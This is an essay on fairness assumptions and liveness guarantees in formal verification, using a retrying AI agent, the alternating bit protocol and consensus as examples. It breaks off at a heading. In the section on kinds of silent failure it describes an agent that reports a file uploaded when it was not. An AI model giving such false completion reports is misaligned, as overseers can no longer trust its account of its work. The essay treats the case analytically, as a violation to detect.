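# Fairness assumptions and silent failure in guarantees about long-running AI agents

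## What an "eventually" guarantee says and what it leaves out

In computer science, a liveness property is a requirement that something good eventually happens, such as a program halting, a message arriving, or a waiting process getting its turn. Proofs of such properties usually rest on a fairness assumption (roughly, that an action that stays possible will eventually happen). Fairness here concerns which of a system's conceivable histories count as ones that can really occur, not the equal treatment of people. The term comes from the study of programs whose parts run at the same time and compete for processors and locks.

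An AI agent, here, is a language model that calls tools in a loop until it meets a stopping condition. People often claim that an agent will eventually finish a long task or catch its own mistakes. Such claims assert liveness properties, and if tools can fail, they need an assumption about how the tools fail. Some computer scientists accept this assumption, some reject it unless there is a particular reason to make it, and others would replace it with a probability or a deadline.

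### An agent that retries

Suppose an agent's only remaining task is to upload a file to a server. Each call to the upload tool either fails, which leaves the agent in the same state, or succeeds, which ends the task.

*Progress, Justness and Fairness* (van Glabbeek and Höfner, 2018) defines a transition system as a set of states, a set of transitions that each lead from one state to another, and one or more initial states. The upload has two states, *waiting* and *done*. The transition *fail* leads from *waiting* back to *waiting*, and *succeed* leads from *waiting* to *done*. A run is one complete possible execution, finite or infinite. For every number of failures, including zero, there is a run in which the call fails that many times and then succeeds. The description of the system also allows a run in which the call fails every time.

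### Safety and liveness

The distinction between safety and liveness properties goes back to Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). A safety property states that something will not happen, such as "the agent never overwrites another user's file". A liveness property states that something must happen, such as "the upload eventually completes". Earlier proofs about single programs had shown that a program gives the right answer if it stops and, separately, that it does stop. Few multiprocess algorithms were supposed to stop, as Lamport recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024), so he had to generalise both parts of the proof.

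Lamport later defined safety rigorously, in 1984, and Alpern and Schneider did the same for liveness in *Defining Liveness* (1985). That paper treats a run as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the run stops, and a property as a set of such sequences.

- P is a safety property if every sequence that violates P has a finite beginning after which every continuation violates P too.
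- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that satisfies P.

A safety violation happens at an identifiable point, and nothing later can repair it. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite beginning. The definition of liveness considers all continuations, including those the system could never produce. "The upload eventually completes" is therefore a liveness property even if the system can't complete the upload, because the classification depends only on the requirement.

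Most real requirements combine safety and liveness, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the agent finishes the task correctly" splits into "the agent never stops with the task undone" (safety) and "the agent eventually stops" (liveness). To split any property P, let S be the smallest safety property that contains it, and let L contain every sequence that either satisfies P or violates S. A sequence in both S and L must then satisfy P. L is a liveness property because every finite record has a continuation in L. If the record has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, the record has already violated S, so all its continuations are in L.

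*The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) provides a compact notation for this, adapting two operators from the logic of tense. G p means that p holds now and at all later times, and F p means that p holds now or at some later time. Combining them, GF p means that p holds infinitely often, since at every point there is still an occurrence to come, and FG p means that from some point on p always holds. The guarantee about the upload is written F done.

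### One bad run is enough

A system satisfies a formula only if all its runs do, so testing F done requires first deciding what counts as a run. The agent might halt after its third failure, even though another call is available and nothing prevents the agent from making it. Van Glabbeek and Höfner observe that if such stoppages count as complete runs, no interesting liveness property ever holds. The usual remedy is to assume progress, meaning that a system that can take a step will take some step. Ordinary implementations nearly always satisfy this assumption, and people often make it without saying so.

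The progress assumption rules out every run that stops while waiting, but not the run that fails forever, because the agent keeps taking steps in that run. Under progress alone, F done is therefore false of the retrying agent because of a single run among infinitely many, however improbable that run is. Justness is a slightly stronger assumption, under which a possible action occurs unless some component it needs takes part in another action. It does not rule out the failing run either, because each failed call occupies the components that a successful call would need.

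A weaker property does hold. The agent can still reach "done" from every state it can get into, so "done" is an always-reachable goal. Lamport distinguished this property from an "eventually" guarantee in 1977, when he noted that Robert Keller, another early writer on parallel programs, used "liveness" to mean only that a condition never becomes impossible. Lamport conceded that this is often adequate in practice, but warned that some unforeseen "resonance" in the implementation might make a process wait far longer than seemed likely. For example, a retry timer might make every attempt in the same busy minute of the server's schedule, so that each attempt could succeed but none does.

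### Weak and strong fairness

For his safety proofs Lamport could allow executions that always step the same process and leave the others frozen. For liveness proofs he had to rule them out. A fairness assumption does this in general: it strikes from the list of runs those in which some action is possible often enough and yet, from some point on, never happens. "Often enough" has two standard readings. Let T be a set of transitions that deserves protection. Weak fairness requires that if T stays possible from some point on, it occurs infinitely often:

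FG possible(T) ⇒ GF occurs(T)

Strong fairness requires the same of a set that merely keeps becoming possible, even if it also keeps becoming impossible in between:

GF possible(T) ⇒ GF occurs(T)

Let T contain only *succeed*. On the run that fails forever, success is possible in every state but never occurs, so the left side of both formulas is true and the right side is false. Each assumption therefore excludes this run. Both keep the runs that end in done, because success is no longer possible after the upload, which makes the left side false. All the remaining runs satisfy F done, which proves the guarantee.

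But whether the guarantee holds depends on the choice of T. If T contains both *fail* and *succeed*, the assumption ensures that the agent gets to make calls, but not that any call succeeds. On the failing run the agent makes calls infinitely often, so the run is fair and the guarantee is false again. Van Glabbeek and Höfner show this with a process of the same shape as the upload, which can repeat one action indefinitely or perform another once and stop. The process is certain to reach its goal under fairness between actions but not under fairness between components, even in the strong form, because it is a single component and keeps getting turns.

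The difference matters for agents because the more familiar kind of fairness, fair scheduling, is not enough to show that a task finishes. Pnueli required fair scheduling to prove termination, meaning that "no processor may be indefinitely delayed while enabled", where "enabled" means able to take a step. A scheduler can meet this requirement while the upload keeps failing, so proving F done also requires an assumption about the server.

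A modelling convention can introduce that assumption unnoticed. In *Liveness*, a session of his tutorial, Lamport explains that in TLA+, a specification language he designed, a statement that executes without changing the state does not count as a step for fairness. If a failed upload leaves the state unchanged, it therefore does not count as a call, and weak fairness of "call the tool" forces a success. If the state also includes a counter of attempts, each failure changes the state and so counts as a call. The failing run is then fair, and the guarantee no longer holds, even though nothing about the server has changed.

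Weak fairness also doesn't guarantee that an action will happen if it keeps switching between possible and impossible. Van Glabbeek and Höfner use a standard example in which two processes share a semaphore, a variable y that starts at 1. The semaphore lets one process at a time into its critical section, which is work that must not overlap with the other's. To enter, a process waits until y is above 0 and lowers it by 1 in the same indivisible step. When it leaves, it raises y again. The goal is that the left-hand process enters at least once.

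In one possible run, the right-hand process keeps entering and leaving forever while the left-hand process waits to enter. The left-hand process can enter whenever y is 1 but not when y is 0, and y keeps alternating. Weak fairness allows this run because entry never stays possible, but strong fairness rules it out because entry becomes possible infinitely often. Lamport's tutorial has readers run a near-identical program through TLC, a tool that searches a model's behaviours for violations. When Lamport did so, TLC returned a behaviour in which one process stays stuck at the entrance forever. Two agents that need the same lock on a code repository could behave like this if one always reacquires the lock just before the other checks it.

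Strong fairness is harder to deliver than weak fairness. Van Glabbeek and Höfner discuss a clerk who serves customers at n windows. They cite Fischer and Paterson's result that any scheduling method needs at least n! storage states to be strongly fair to the windows, while a weakly fair one needs n. For ten windows, that is 3,628,800 states compared with 10.

### Why nothing raises an alarm

Suppose the fairness assumption is false and the server never accepts the file. We might try to detect this with a monitor, a program that watches a run and returns verdicts on a property. But executions may be infinite, and a monitor sees only a finite beginning (Bollig, *Runtime Verification*, 2026). A common scheme, due to Bauer and colleagues, has three verdicts. The verdict on a finite record is *true* if every infinite continuation satisfies the property, *false* if every infinite continuation violates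 it, and undecided otherwise. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) gives this scheme a new semantics with machine-checked proofs.

After n failed calls, the next call could succeed or every later call could fail, so the verdict on F done is undecided however large n is. The verdict becomes *true* when a call succeeds, and the monitor can then stop, but it can never become *false*. By contrast, the verdict on a safety property such as "the agent never overwrites another user's file" becomes *false* at the first overwritten file and stays undecided until then. A liveness failure is silent in the basic sense that it raises no alarm, because nothing observed so far contradicts the guarantee.

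Someone who knows which algorithm produced a run may be able to infer that it will never finish. Suppose the server revokes the agent's credential, so that no later call can succeed. The agent is then in a trap, a state from which it can no longer reach the goal, and a monitor that observes the revocation and has a model of its effects can return *false*. But if the revocation produces the same error message as a passing outage, a monitor that reads only error messages can't distinguish the two. Bollig describes a system where the fault is invisible and everything after it looks like normal operation, so no observer can ever detect it. In another of his systems, an event that reveals the fault always follows it, but the delay has no upper limit, so for any number of steps D, some faulty run looks healthy for D steps after the fault.

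Building the fairness assumption into the monitor's model makes matters worse. If the model contains only fair runs, and fairness rules out runs in which the call fails forever, then every run reaches done. By the definition of the verdicts, "the upload eventually completes" is then *true* before the agent makes its first call and still *true* after a thousand failures.

Unfairness can't be observed directly either. Lamport points out that weak and strong fairness are themselves liveness properties, since only the complete behaviour can show that either has failed. Van Glabbeek and Höfner require any sensible notion of fairness to satisfy a condition called feasibility, which means that every finite partial run has a fair continuation. They prove that weak and strong fairness satisfy it whenever each state offers at most countably many protected sets of actions. The proof builds the continuation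 by keeping a priority list of the sets that have become possible and always performing an action from the highest-ranked set that is possible now. Only finitely many sets rank above any given one, so if a set keeps becoming possible, an action from it is eventually performed. In the agent's case, the next call can succeed even after a million failures, and the whole run then counts as fair.

Feasibility also explains why frozen processes did not affect Lamport's safety proofs. If an unfair run breaks a safety property, it does so within a finite beginning, and some fair run begins the same way. Assuming fairness therefore never makes a broken safety property hold, and it matters only where no finite record could show that the assumption was false.

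A proof under fairness therefore gives what van Glabbeek and Höfner call a conditional guarantee. The property holds as long as the system behaves fairly, and otherwise "all bets are off". This is useful because it rules out design flaws other than the reliance on fairness itself. For the agent, the theorem has the form "if success is not postponed forever, the upload completes". On the run that fails forever, the condition is false, so the theorem is still true even though the file never arrives.

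### Three things "silent" can mean

People who worry that an agent will fail silently may have quite different failures in mind, and the remedies differ.

In the case described so far, the run never ends. The agent keeps calling, and because a later call could still succeed, no log of failures can refute the guarantee. The failure is silent only in that sense, since the log may contain thousands of error messages. A person reading the log can decide to give up, but that decision applies a limit that "eventually" does not contain. A log can refute a requirement only if the requirement includes a limit, such as completion within a thousand calls (bounded liveness). The limit can be very large. Lamport remarks that a promise that a program will halt within a billion years is already a safety property, because a finite stretch of the run is enough to show that the promise was broken.

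In a false completion, the agent stops and reports that it has uploaded the file when it has not. Alpern and Schneider list this kind of error, stopping in a state that does not meet the specification, among the standard violations of safety. The formula G(reported ⇒ done) fails at the moment of the report, so a finite record is enough to prove the violation. The failure is silent only if the record leaves out the relevant fact, for instance because it contains the agent's messages but not the contents of the server. Assuming fairness does not rule out this failure. Requiring only liveness can even hide it, since an agent that always reports success after its first call satisfies "eventually the agent reports success" without uploading anything.

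A proof can be valid at every step even if nobody has checked that the server is fair in the sense the proof requires. Leaving that premise unchecked is a fault in how the argument is used, and it may not show up in any run. The premise is easy to overlook. In the form of specification Lamport came to prefer, one formula describes the initial states, another the possible steps, and a third what must eventually happen, usually in terms of fairness. The description of the steps can run to hundreds of lines, while the third part takes a few at most. Any formal proof leaves a similar gap. Lamport noted in 1977 that one must still verify that the model represents the actual program and that the proved properties amount to the behaviour one wanted. He added that no formal proof of this is possible at the bottom, where the hardware must match its logical design, or at the top, where the user must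 be satisfied.

A thousand successful uploads do not establish the fairness assumption, because a system that has behaved well so far may still behave unfairly later. Evidence for the assumption has to come mostly from other sources, such as the scheduler's code or what is known about why the server rejects calls. Lamport advises implementers to know whether an algorithm satisfies a liveness property only under a strong fairness assumption about some step. For the retrying agent, that step is the successful upload, and its fairness depends on the server, which the agent's developers may not control.

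## The case for fairness as a working assumption

Nobody can confirm a fairness assumption by watching a system, so its defenders have to justify it some other way. They argue mainly that it lets people write proofs without considering how fast the parts of a system run, and that nobody can check the liveness of some designs without it.

### Proofs that ignore speed

The usual way to prove that a sequential program stops, due to Robert Floyd, is to give every state a rank, such as a natural number, and show that each step lowers the rank. A rank can't fall forever, so the program stops. Lehmann, Pnueli and Stavi showed in *Impartiality, Justice and Fairness* (1981) that this method fails for a program with just two processes. One process sets a variable b to false, and the other loops while b is true. Each pass through the loop leaves the state unchanged, so the rank can't fall. Yet the program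 stops on every fair run, because the first process eventually gets its turn.

The method of Lehmann and colleagues places weaker conditions on the rank. The rank must never rise, and in every unfinished state some process must be able to lower it with a step and must stay able to until the rank falls. On an infinite run the rank eventually stops falling, and from then on one process could always lower it but never acts. Weak fairness, which they call justice, excludes such a run, so every weakly fair run stops. They also proved the converse, that a suitable rank exists if a program stops on all its weakly fair runs.

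One of their examples computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The first process subtracts the second number from the first when the first is larger, and otherwise does nothing. The second process does the reverse. Starting from 12 and 8, the program reaches 4 and 8, then 4 and 4, where it stops. The rank is the sum of the two numbers, which falls from 20 to 12 to 8. If only the second process ever runs, the numbers stay at 12 and 8. But the proof still holds if the second process takes a million idle steps before the first process runs.

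The argument from abstraction is that a proof assuming only fairness still holds when the program moves to a faster chip or one fair scheduler replaces another. Apt, Pnueli and Stavi (1984) describe fairness as a very general model of processors whose relative speeds may vary without limit, provided the ratio stays finite. A proof that relied on one process being at most three times as fast as the other might not hold on the new chip. In *Fair Termination of Concurrent Processes*, a chapter of *Fairness*, Francez (1986) also gives concurrency as the main reason to study programs that stop only on fair runs.

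Fairness can also be a requirement on the scheduler. Van Glabbeek and Höfner point out that a specification can use fairness to state which runs an implementation must rule out, without prescribing how. Anything that follows from the specification then holds for every implementation that meets the requirement. This use of fairness is easier to defend because someone is responsible for making the assumption true.

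Edsger Dijkstra argued in his *Position Paper on "Fairness"* that, in Lamport's summary, fairness is a meaningless requirement because no finite observation can verify it. Schneider and Lamport (1988) replied in *Another Position Paper on Fairness* that the same argument would make termination meaningless. Lamport had also written a parody, *EWD 1013*, which repeats Dijkstra's paper with "termination" in place of "fairness". The reply is effective against anyone who wants to keep termination as a requirement, but not against someone who would replace both requirements with a deadline. Lamport later added that the real argument for fairness, missing from the published reply, is that it is useful for reasoning about concurrent systems.

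### The alternating bit protocol

The standard example of fairness's usefulness is a protocol that sends items from a sender A to a receiver B over channels that may lose messages but never reorder them. In *The Alternating Bit Protocol*, Lamport has A attach a one-bit number to each item. Suppose the last item B accepted had the number 1.

1. A chooses the next item, numbers it 0 and sends it. A keeps resending the same message until it receives an acknowledgement numbered 0.
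2. B has been sending acknowledgement 1 all this time. When the new message arrives, its number differs from that of B's last item, so B stores the item and starts sending acknowledgement 0. B discards any further copies, because their number matches the item it already has.
3. A ignores any acknowledgement 1 that is still arriving. The first acknowledgement 0 tells A that B has the item, so A chooses another, numbers it 1, and the cycle repeats with the numbers swapped.

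One bit is enough because the channels preserve order. The acknowledgements in transit might be 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, but the value never changes more than once along the queue, so A can't mistake an acknowledgement left over from two items ago for a current one.

Lamport first checks safety. With three possible items and at most three messages in each queue, the TLC model checker finds 960 distinct states. One condition is that if the next acknowledgement in the queue matches A's current number, A and B hold the same item. None of these checks depends on a message arriving. The protocol delivers no wrong, repeated or out-of-order item, even over a channel that loses every message.

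Its liveness property, that items keep getting through, does depend on the channel. If the channel may lose every message, then any protocol has a run in which B receives nothing and so can't learn what A wanted to send. Without a fairness assumption, every protocol therefore fails the liveness requirement, however well designed it is.

Suppose a programmer tries to save bandwidth by having B acknowledge each item only once, when it first arrives. If the channel loses that acknowledgement, A resends the item forever and B discards every copy. No safety check finds this design error, because B never accepts anything wrong. Without a fairness assumption, a liveness check can't distinguish the modified version from the original protocol, because both fail. Now assume that if a process keeps sending, the channel eventually delivers something. The original passes because both sides keep resending.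 The modified version still fails because the assumption doesn't guarantee delivery of an acknowledgement that B sends only once.

This is why van Glabbeek and Höfner call the assumption "indispensable" here. They argue against assuming fairness by default, using the example of a caller, Bob, whose calls Alice may never answer. But they count this protocol among the justified exceptions.

The fairness assumption must also apply to the right action. In the second part of the tutorial, Lamport first requires weak fairness of the two processes, and TLC returns a run that cycles through four states forever. A sends its message, B sends an acknowledgement, and the channel loses the acknowledgement every time. Both processes keep taking steps, so the run satisfies weak fairness. Requiring strong fairness of the processes produces the same error, because each process can always send something and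 does so infinitely often.

Only strong fairness of the *receiving* action rules out the run. As with the semaphore, weak fairness is not enough, because each loss can empty the queue and so disable receiving. Lamport therefore splits A and B into two processes each, a weakly fair one that sends and a strongly fair one that receives. He does not require the process that loses messages to be fair, because the protocol does not need losses. The assumption about the receiver is really a claim about the channel, just as the retrying agent's assumption was a claim about the server.

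### Consensus when one process may crash

Some guarantees are impossible even with fair delivery. In the consensus problem, several processes each start with a 0 or a 1 and must decide on one of those values. No two may decide differently (agreement), both outcomes must be possible, and every process that doesn't crash must eventually decide (termination). *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that no deterministic protocol can guarantee all three conditions if even one process may crash. In the paper's model, channels lose no messages, but messages may take any finite time to arrive and processes may run at any speed.

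In the proof, a situation is undecided if both outcomes, 0 and 1, are still reachable from it. Some starting situation must be undecided. If none were, changing the starting values one process at a time would at some point flip the outcome from 0 to 1. But the process whose value changed might crash before sending anything. The other processes could not then distinguish the two cases, so they would have to reach the same decision in both.

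The second part shows that the system can always remain undecided. Any waiting message can be delivered, possibly after some others, in a way that leaves the outcome open. Otherwise, the outcome would at some point depend on the order of two events at a single process. If that process then fell silent, the others would have to decide without knowing the order. Repeating this step for each process in turn, always choosing its oldest waiting message, produces an infinite run in which no process ever decides.

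On that run no process crashes, every process keeps getting turns, and every message arrives, so the run is fair in all the ordinary senses of scheduling and delivery. The mere possibility of a crash causes the problem, because the other processes can't tell a crashed process from a slow one.

So termination needs a stronger assumption. In *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer assume limits on message delays and on the relative speeds of the processes. In one version, the limits are known but hold only after some unknown time. In the other, they always hold but their values are unknown. This second version resembles finitary fairness, where each run has its own bound on postponement.

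In their protocol for crashes, which requires more than half the processes to survive, the processes take turns as coordinator. A coordinator may decide on a value only after enough processes have committed to it that any later coordinator must hear from at least one of them. Late messages can waste a turn, but they can't lead a later coordinator to a conflicting decision. Once messages arrive on time, a working coordinator completes its turn and decides.

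Agreement therefore holds however late the messages are, so no two processes decide differently. Termination is guaranteed only if the timing limits eventually hold. Otherwise, the processes may wait forever. In practice, the limits only have to hold long enough for the protocol to finish.

The alternating bit protocol's guarantees divide the same way. This is a good trade-off for an engineer if a long wait does less harm than a wrong answer.

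### Tests for a fairness assumption

Fairness assumptions need limits, because if we could assume whatever makes a proof succeed, we could assume the conclusion. In *Appraising Fairness in Languages for Distributed Programming* (1988), Apt, Francez and Katz proposed three tests for these assumptions. The first and most important is feasibility, which requires every finite partial run to have a fair continuation. A scheduler can't foresee the rest of the run, so it must never be able to reach a point from which no fair continuation is possible.

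Some natural-sounding fairness assumptions are impossible for any scheduler to meet. Suppose fairness required a program to choose equally often between any two options that both keep becoming available. Apt and colleagues give a program that starts a counter at 1 and adds 1 at every step. The first option is always available, but the second is available only when the counter is a multiple of 3. The program can take the second option at most once in every three steps, so no run is fair.

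Lehmann and colleagues had found a similar problem with impartiality, the assumption that every process acts infinitely often. They considered a program in which one process takes a single step and stops while the other counts upwards forever. No infinite run of this program is impartial, so under impartiality the program would count as always terminating. They rejected this as unreasonable and turned to justice, which does not require a finished process to keep acting.

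Lamport goes further in *Fairness and Hyperfairness*, arguing that only one language-independent definition distinguishes fairness from liveness in general. That definition is essentially feasibility, which he calls machine closure and applies to individual specifications rather than whole programming languages.

Suppose the server can revoke the retrying agent's credential, and we assume that the upload eventually succeeds. No continuation after a revocation satisfies this assumption, so it implies that the server never revokes the credential. The feasibility test exposes this safety claim, which nobody stated or checked. More generally, fairness can exclude endless bad luck, but van Glabbeek and Höfner note that no feasible fairness assumption can guarantee a goal if some partial run leads to a trap.

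Feasibility doesn't make an assumption true, however, since the real server may still reject every file.

The second test, equivalence robustness, requires that swapping the order of independent actions not change whether a run is fair. Otherwise fairness would depend on the processors' relative speeds or the observer's position, which would undermine the argument from abstraction. Apt and colleagues give an example in which one process can act only when two others are free at the same moment. In one run, both are repeatedly free together but the process never acts, so the run violates strong fairness. Delaying some private steps of the other two produces an equivalent run, in which each process does the same things in the same order but the two are never free together. This run is strongly fair because the process never has a chance to act. Apt and colleagues call such patterns "conspiracies".

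The third test, liveness enhancement, requires that the assumption guarantee termination for at least one program that might otherwise run forever. An assumption that fails this test complicates the scheduler for no benefit.

Apt and colleagues applied the three tests to six notions of fairness, covering processes, channels and individual communications in weak and strong forms. For CSP, a language in which two processes communicate by a synchronised handshake, only strong fairness of processes passes all three. When three or more processes must synchronise, none passes. When senders don't wait for receivers, strong fairness of receive operations and strong fairness of individual messages both pass. A fairness assumption that suits one design may therefore be inadequate after someone changes how its parts communicate.

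### Writing the assumption down

A careful proof can make much of this visible. *Refinement Proofs in Rust Using Ghost Locks* (Bílý, Pereira et al., 2023), for example, presents a way to prove that Rust programs behave as an abstract model requires. In its main example, node A sends a number to node B, which computes a response and sends it back. The network may lose messages in either direction, so A resends the number if no response arrives in time.

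One desired property is that every number eventually gets a response. It fails if either channel loses everything, even though A may go on sending. The proof therefore assumes, for each channel, that either the queue is empty from some point on or the node at the other end receives infinitely often:

FG empty ∨ GF receives

This assumption is another form of the strong fairness formula, since a node can receive whenever the queue is not empty. The proof introduces it where the program calls network operations, because the network is not part of the verified code. A reader can find it there and ask whether the real network satisfies it.

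Other assumptions are harder to find. The proof also assumes that the thread scheduler and the rest of the execution environment work correctly, but Bílý and colleagues say their technique builds this assumption in, so it doesn't appear in the specifications.

They also verified a simplified version of Memcached, a program that stores data in memory for other programs to retrieve. They proved that the server keeps sending responses on every connection, provided that new clients keep connecting and each client keeps sending commands. The proof encodes both conditions by assuming that two operations, *accept* and *read*, always terminate. This assumption is a claim about what the server's users will do, though someone who reads it alone might take it for a technical detail about library calls. The liveness proof also ignores error handling.

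Stating and proving liveness added only about 10% to both the annotations and the verification time for Memcached and a queue. The proof for Paxos, a consensus algorithm, covered safety but not liveness.

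## The case against assuming fairness by default

Van Glabbeek and Höfner accept fairness for the alternating bit protocol but object to assuming it everywhere. They argue that a fairness assumption amounts to believing that anyone who tries something often enough will eventually succeed, and that "nothing in our understanding of the physical universe" supports this. They consider the belief justified only in special cases and propose justness as the default instead.

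### Bob's calls and Cataline's breakfast

In their main example, Bob keeps phoning Alice, and he wants to get through once. She can always either answer or do something else, such as eat an apple, after which she has the same choice again. Until Bob gets through, the model has the same structure as the model of the retrying agent's upload.

Every standard notion of fairness, weak or strong, excludes the run in which Alice eats apples forever. Fairness between actions excludes it because answering stays possible but never happens. Fairness between components, which didn't help the retrying agent, also excludes it, because Bob is a separate component here. The call is the only action he can take part in, so he could always act but never does. Anyone who assumes fairness can therefore prove that Bob will reach Alice, even though she may have broken up with him and may never answer.

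Van Glabbeek (2019), in *Ensuring Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems*, gives a more practical example. A routing protocol for a wireless network should deliver a packet if a chain of working links connects the sender to the destination and no link in the network fails before the packet arrives. A reasonable model lets links appear and disappear at any time, so delivery always remains possible. Full fairness, the strongest fairness assumption, treats any goal that always remains reachable as guaranteed. Delivery therefore counts as guaranteed without either condition, even in a network where the links the packet needs never appear.

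Now suppose that Alice and Bob make an endless series of calls in London, while Cataline wants to eat a croissant in Paris. A model that covers both cities has a run in which the calls continue forever and Cataline never eats, even though nothing in London can stop her from eating. The progress assumption does not rule out this run, because the system as a whole keeps taking steps.

Bob's problem and Cataline's have the same diagram, with one action that can repeat forever and another that reaches the goal. Assuming fairness guarantees that both goals are reached, but assuming progress doesn't guarantee either. To distinguish the two cases, the model has to include who takes part in each action.

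### What justness requires

Van Glabbeek and Höfner assign two sets of components to each transition t. The set npc(t) contains the components that must take part in t, and afc(t) contains the components that t affects. A transition u interferes with t if it affects something t needs:

npc(t) ∩ afc(u) ≠ ∅

A run is just if, whenever a transition t is possible, some transition that interferes with t occurs later. That transition can be t itself, since every transition must affect at least one component it needs.

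- Eating the croissant needs only Cataline, and the calls affect only Alice and Bob. Nothing on the run of endless calls interferes with eating, so the run is not just. Excluding it guarantees the breakfast.
- Answering Bob needs both Alice and Bob, and eating an apple affects Alice. Every apple interferes with answering, so the run of endless apples is just and Bob has no guarantee.
- A successful upload needs the agent and the server, and a failed call affects at least the agent, so the run that fails forever is just.

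If one agent keeps retrying while another is ready to write to a database that the first never touches, justness still guarantees that the write will happen, however long the retries continue. There is no such guarantee if both agents need the same lock, because an agent that takes the lock affects a component that the other needs.

The components an action needs can differ from the components it affects. Seeing a red traffic light requires the light but doesn't affect it, so drivers looking at the light can't delay its change to green. A broadcast requires only the sender but affects everyone who receives it.

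Fairness assumptions apply to actions that are possible forever or infinitely often, whereas justness applies as soon as an action is possible once. In this respect justness resembles progress, but it applies to groups of components instead of the whole system. Van Glabbeek and Höfner also prove that justness is equivalent to a form of fairness in which each new opportunity counts as a separate event. Under this definition, every possible success on the run that fails forever is a different event, and none stays possible for more than one attempt. The dispute is partly about whether Bob's thousandth call is another chance at the same event or a new event that need not happen.

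Justness also applies only to actions under the system's own control. In *Justness*, van Glabbeek (2019) calls actions that the environment can prevent "blocking". For example, eating a croissant is a blocking action if the bakery may have none, so justness doesn't guarantee it. The same would be true of an agent's step that waits for a person's approval.

The modeller must also decide what each action needs. Suppose one process wants to set a variable y to 0, while another keeps adding 1 to y as long as y is positive. If a write never has to wait for the memory, justness guarantees that y becomes 0. If the memory handles only one access at a time, every addition interferes with the write, and justness no longer guarantees this. Van Glabbeek and Höfner find the second model more plausible. So even if justness is a reasonable default, a proof that uses it depends on modelling the components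 correctly.

### "Fair" has no single meaning

The retrying agent's guarantee depends on which sets of transitions the fairness assumption covers. Van Glabbeek and Höfner call these sets tasks and compare six general ways to choose them, such as one task per action name, per component or per transition. Each way has a weak and a strong version, giving twelve notions of fairness.

Fairness assumptions can't all be ranked from weaker to stronger. For the retrying agent, weak fairness between actions is enough to prove that the upload completes, while strong fairness between components is not. In another system, one agent has a single file to upload, a second agent uploads files forever, and the model labels all these actions "upload". Weak fairness with one task per component guarantees that the first agent uploads its file, but with one task per action name, the second agent's uploads satisfy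 even strong fairness, and the first agent may never upload anything. A statement that a property "holds under strong fairness" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the tasks.

Redrawing a program's state diagram can also change what fairness guarantees. In the example with y, if the diagram uses one state for all positive values, setting y to 0 is a single transition that stays possible, and fairness between transitions guarantees that it happens. If the diagram has a separate state for each value of y, each state has its own transition to 0. Each of these transitions is possible only briefly, so the same assumption no longer guarantees that y is ever set to 0.

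Sometimes neither weak nor strong fairness fits. The clerk who serves several windows is again an example. While she serves one customer she can't start on another, so no window stays available throughout, and weak fairness allows her to serve window 1 forever. Strong fairness excludes this but demands too much. Suppose a customer comes to window 3 each day just after the clerk turns to window 1, and leaves just before she finishes at window 2. Strong fairness requires her to serve window 3 eventually. A clerk who visits the windows in order never does, so she is not strongly fair.

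Van Glabbeek and Höfner propose an intermediate notion, "strong weak fairness", which requires the system to eventually meet a request that stands permanently if it can meet that request infinitely often. Visiting the windows in order satisfies this, because customers who go home interrupt their own requests.

### Splitting one action into two

Weak fairness also depends on how finely the model describes an action. Suppose Alice keeps phoning other people instead of eating apples. If each call is a single action, she can answer Bob in every state of the run, so weak fairness excludes the run in which she never answers him.

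If each call is now split into looking up a number and dialling it, and Alice can't answer Bob between the two steps, then she can answer him only in every other state. Because answering never stays possible, weak fairness allows the run and the proof fails. Alice behaves as before, and only the description is more detailed. All the weak notions in the survey have this defect.

A developer could cause the same failure by splitting an unsuccessful upload into two steps, sending the request and receiving the error. If the upload can't succeed between these steps, weak fairness is no longer enough to prove F done.

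One remedy is to assume strong fairness, which still excludes the run because answering keeps becoming possible. But this means assuming more about Alice because someone wrote a more detailed model. Van Glabbeek and Höfner also consider a stricter reading of "stays possible", which requires an action to remain possible during each step as well as between steps. Splitting an action then makes no difference, but Bob has no guarantee in either model because Alice can't answer him while she is phoning someone else.

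### Where justness is too weak

Justness is not enough to prove that a protocol for an unreliable channel will deliver messages. Losing a message and delivering one both involve the channel, so a run in which the channel loses every message is still just. Proving delivery therefore requires a fairness assumption.

Van Glabbeek proposes assuming justness for the whole system and adding fairness only for particular actions where there is a reason to expect it. A specification then consists of a description of the system, which determines the just runs, and a separate list of fairness formulas. For the retrying agent, the list would contain the claim that success can't stay possible forever without happening. A reader could then ask what facts about the server support that claim. When van Glabbeek and colleagues specified a real routing protocol this way, they needed assumptions of the same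 intermediate kind as the clerk's.

Other researchers give fairness a larger role. In *Fair Termination of Asynchronous Binary Sessions*, Padovani and Zavattaro (2025) describe a server that splits a client's request into tasks for a worker. After each task, the server sends either another task or a stop signal, and the client gets a response only after the server has stopped and gathered the results. Proving that the client gets a response requires assuming that the server eventually stops sending tasks. Justness doesn't guarantee this, because the server can always be occupied with sending another task. They argue that nearly any proof about a message in one session (a structured exchange between two processes) may need the assumption that every other session ends. They therefore designed a type system, a set of rules for checking programs before they run, that ensures termination under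 fairness.

Fairness is easier to defend here than in Bob's case because someone can read the server's code to check whether each real request produces a finite number of tasks. If it does, the endless loop exists only because the model leaves that number out. Bob has no comparable way to find out whether Alice will ever answer.

Defenders of fairness also appeal to probability. If success is impossible, they argue, the model shouldn't include it, and if each attempt has the same positive chance of success, endless attempts will eventually succeed with probability 1. Van Glabbeek replies that the chance may shrink with each attempt. For example, if Alice answers the nth call with probability 1/(n + 1)², every call has some chance of being answered, but the probability that she never answers is one half.

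Van Glabbeek also reports a disagreement with a referee about a device that reads a 0 or a 1 and passes it on. Fairness implies that the device will eventually read a 1, but van Glabbeek objected that someone might install it where only 0s arrive. The referee replied that this would need a different model, with a state in which a 1 can no longer arrive. Van Glabbeek answered that a model of the device shouldn't depend on where people install it.

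The referee's position is reasonable when the modeller knows the environment. But van Glabbeek points out that modellers often include an outcome without knowing whether it has any chance of occurring. The retrying agent's developers are in this situation if they don't know why the server rejects the file.

### Making the assumption explicit

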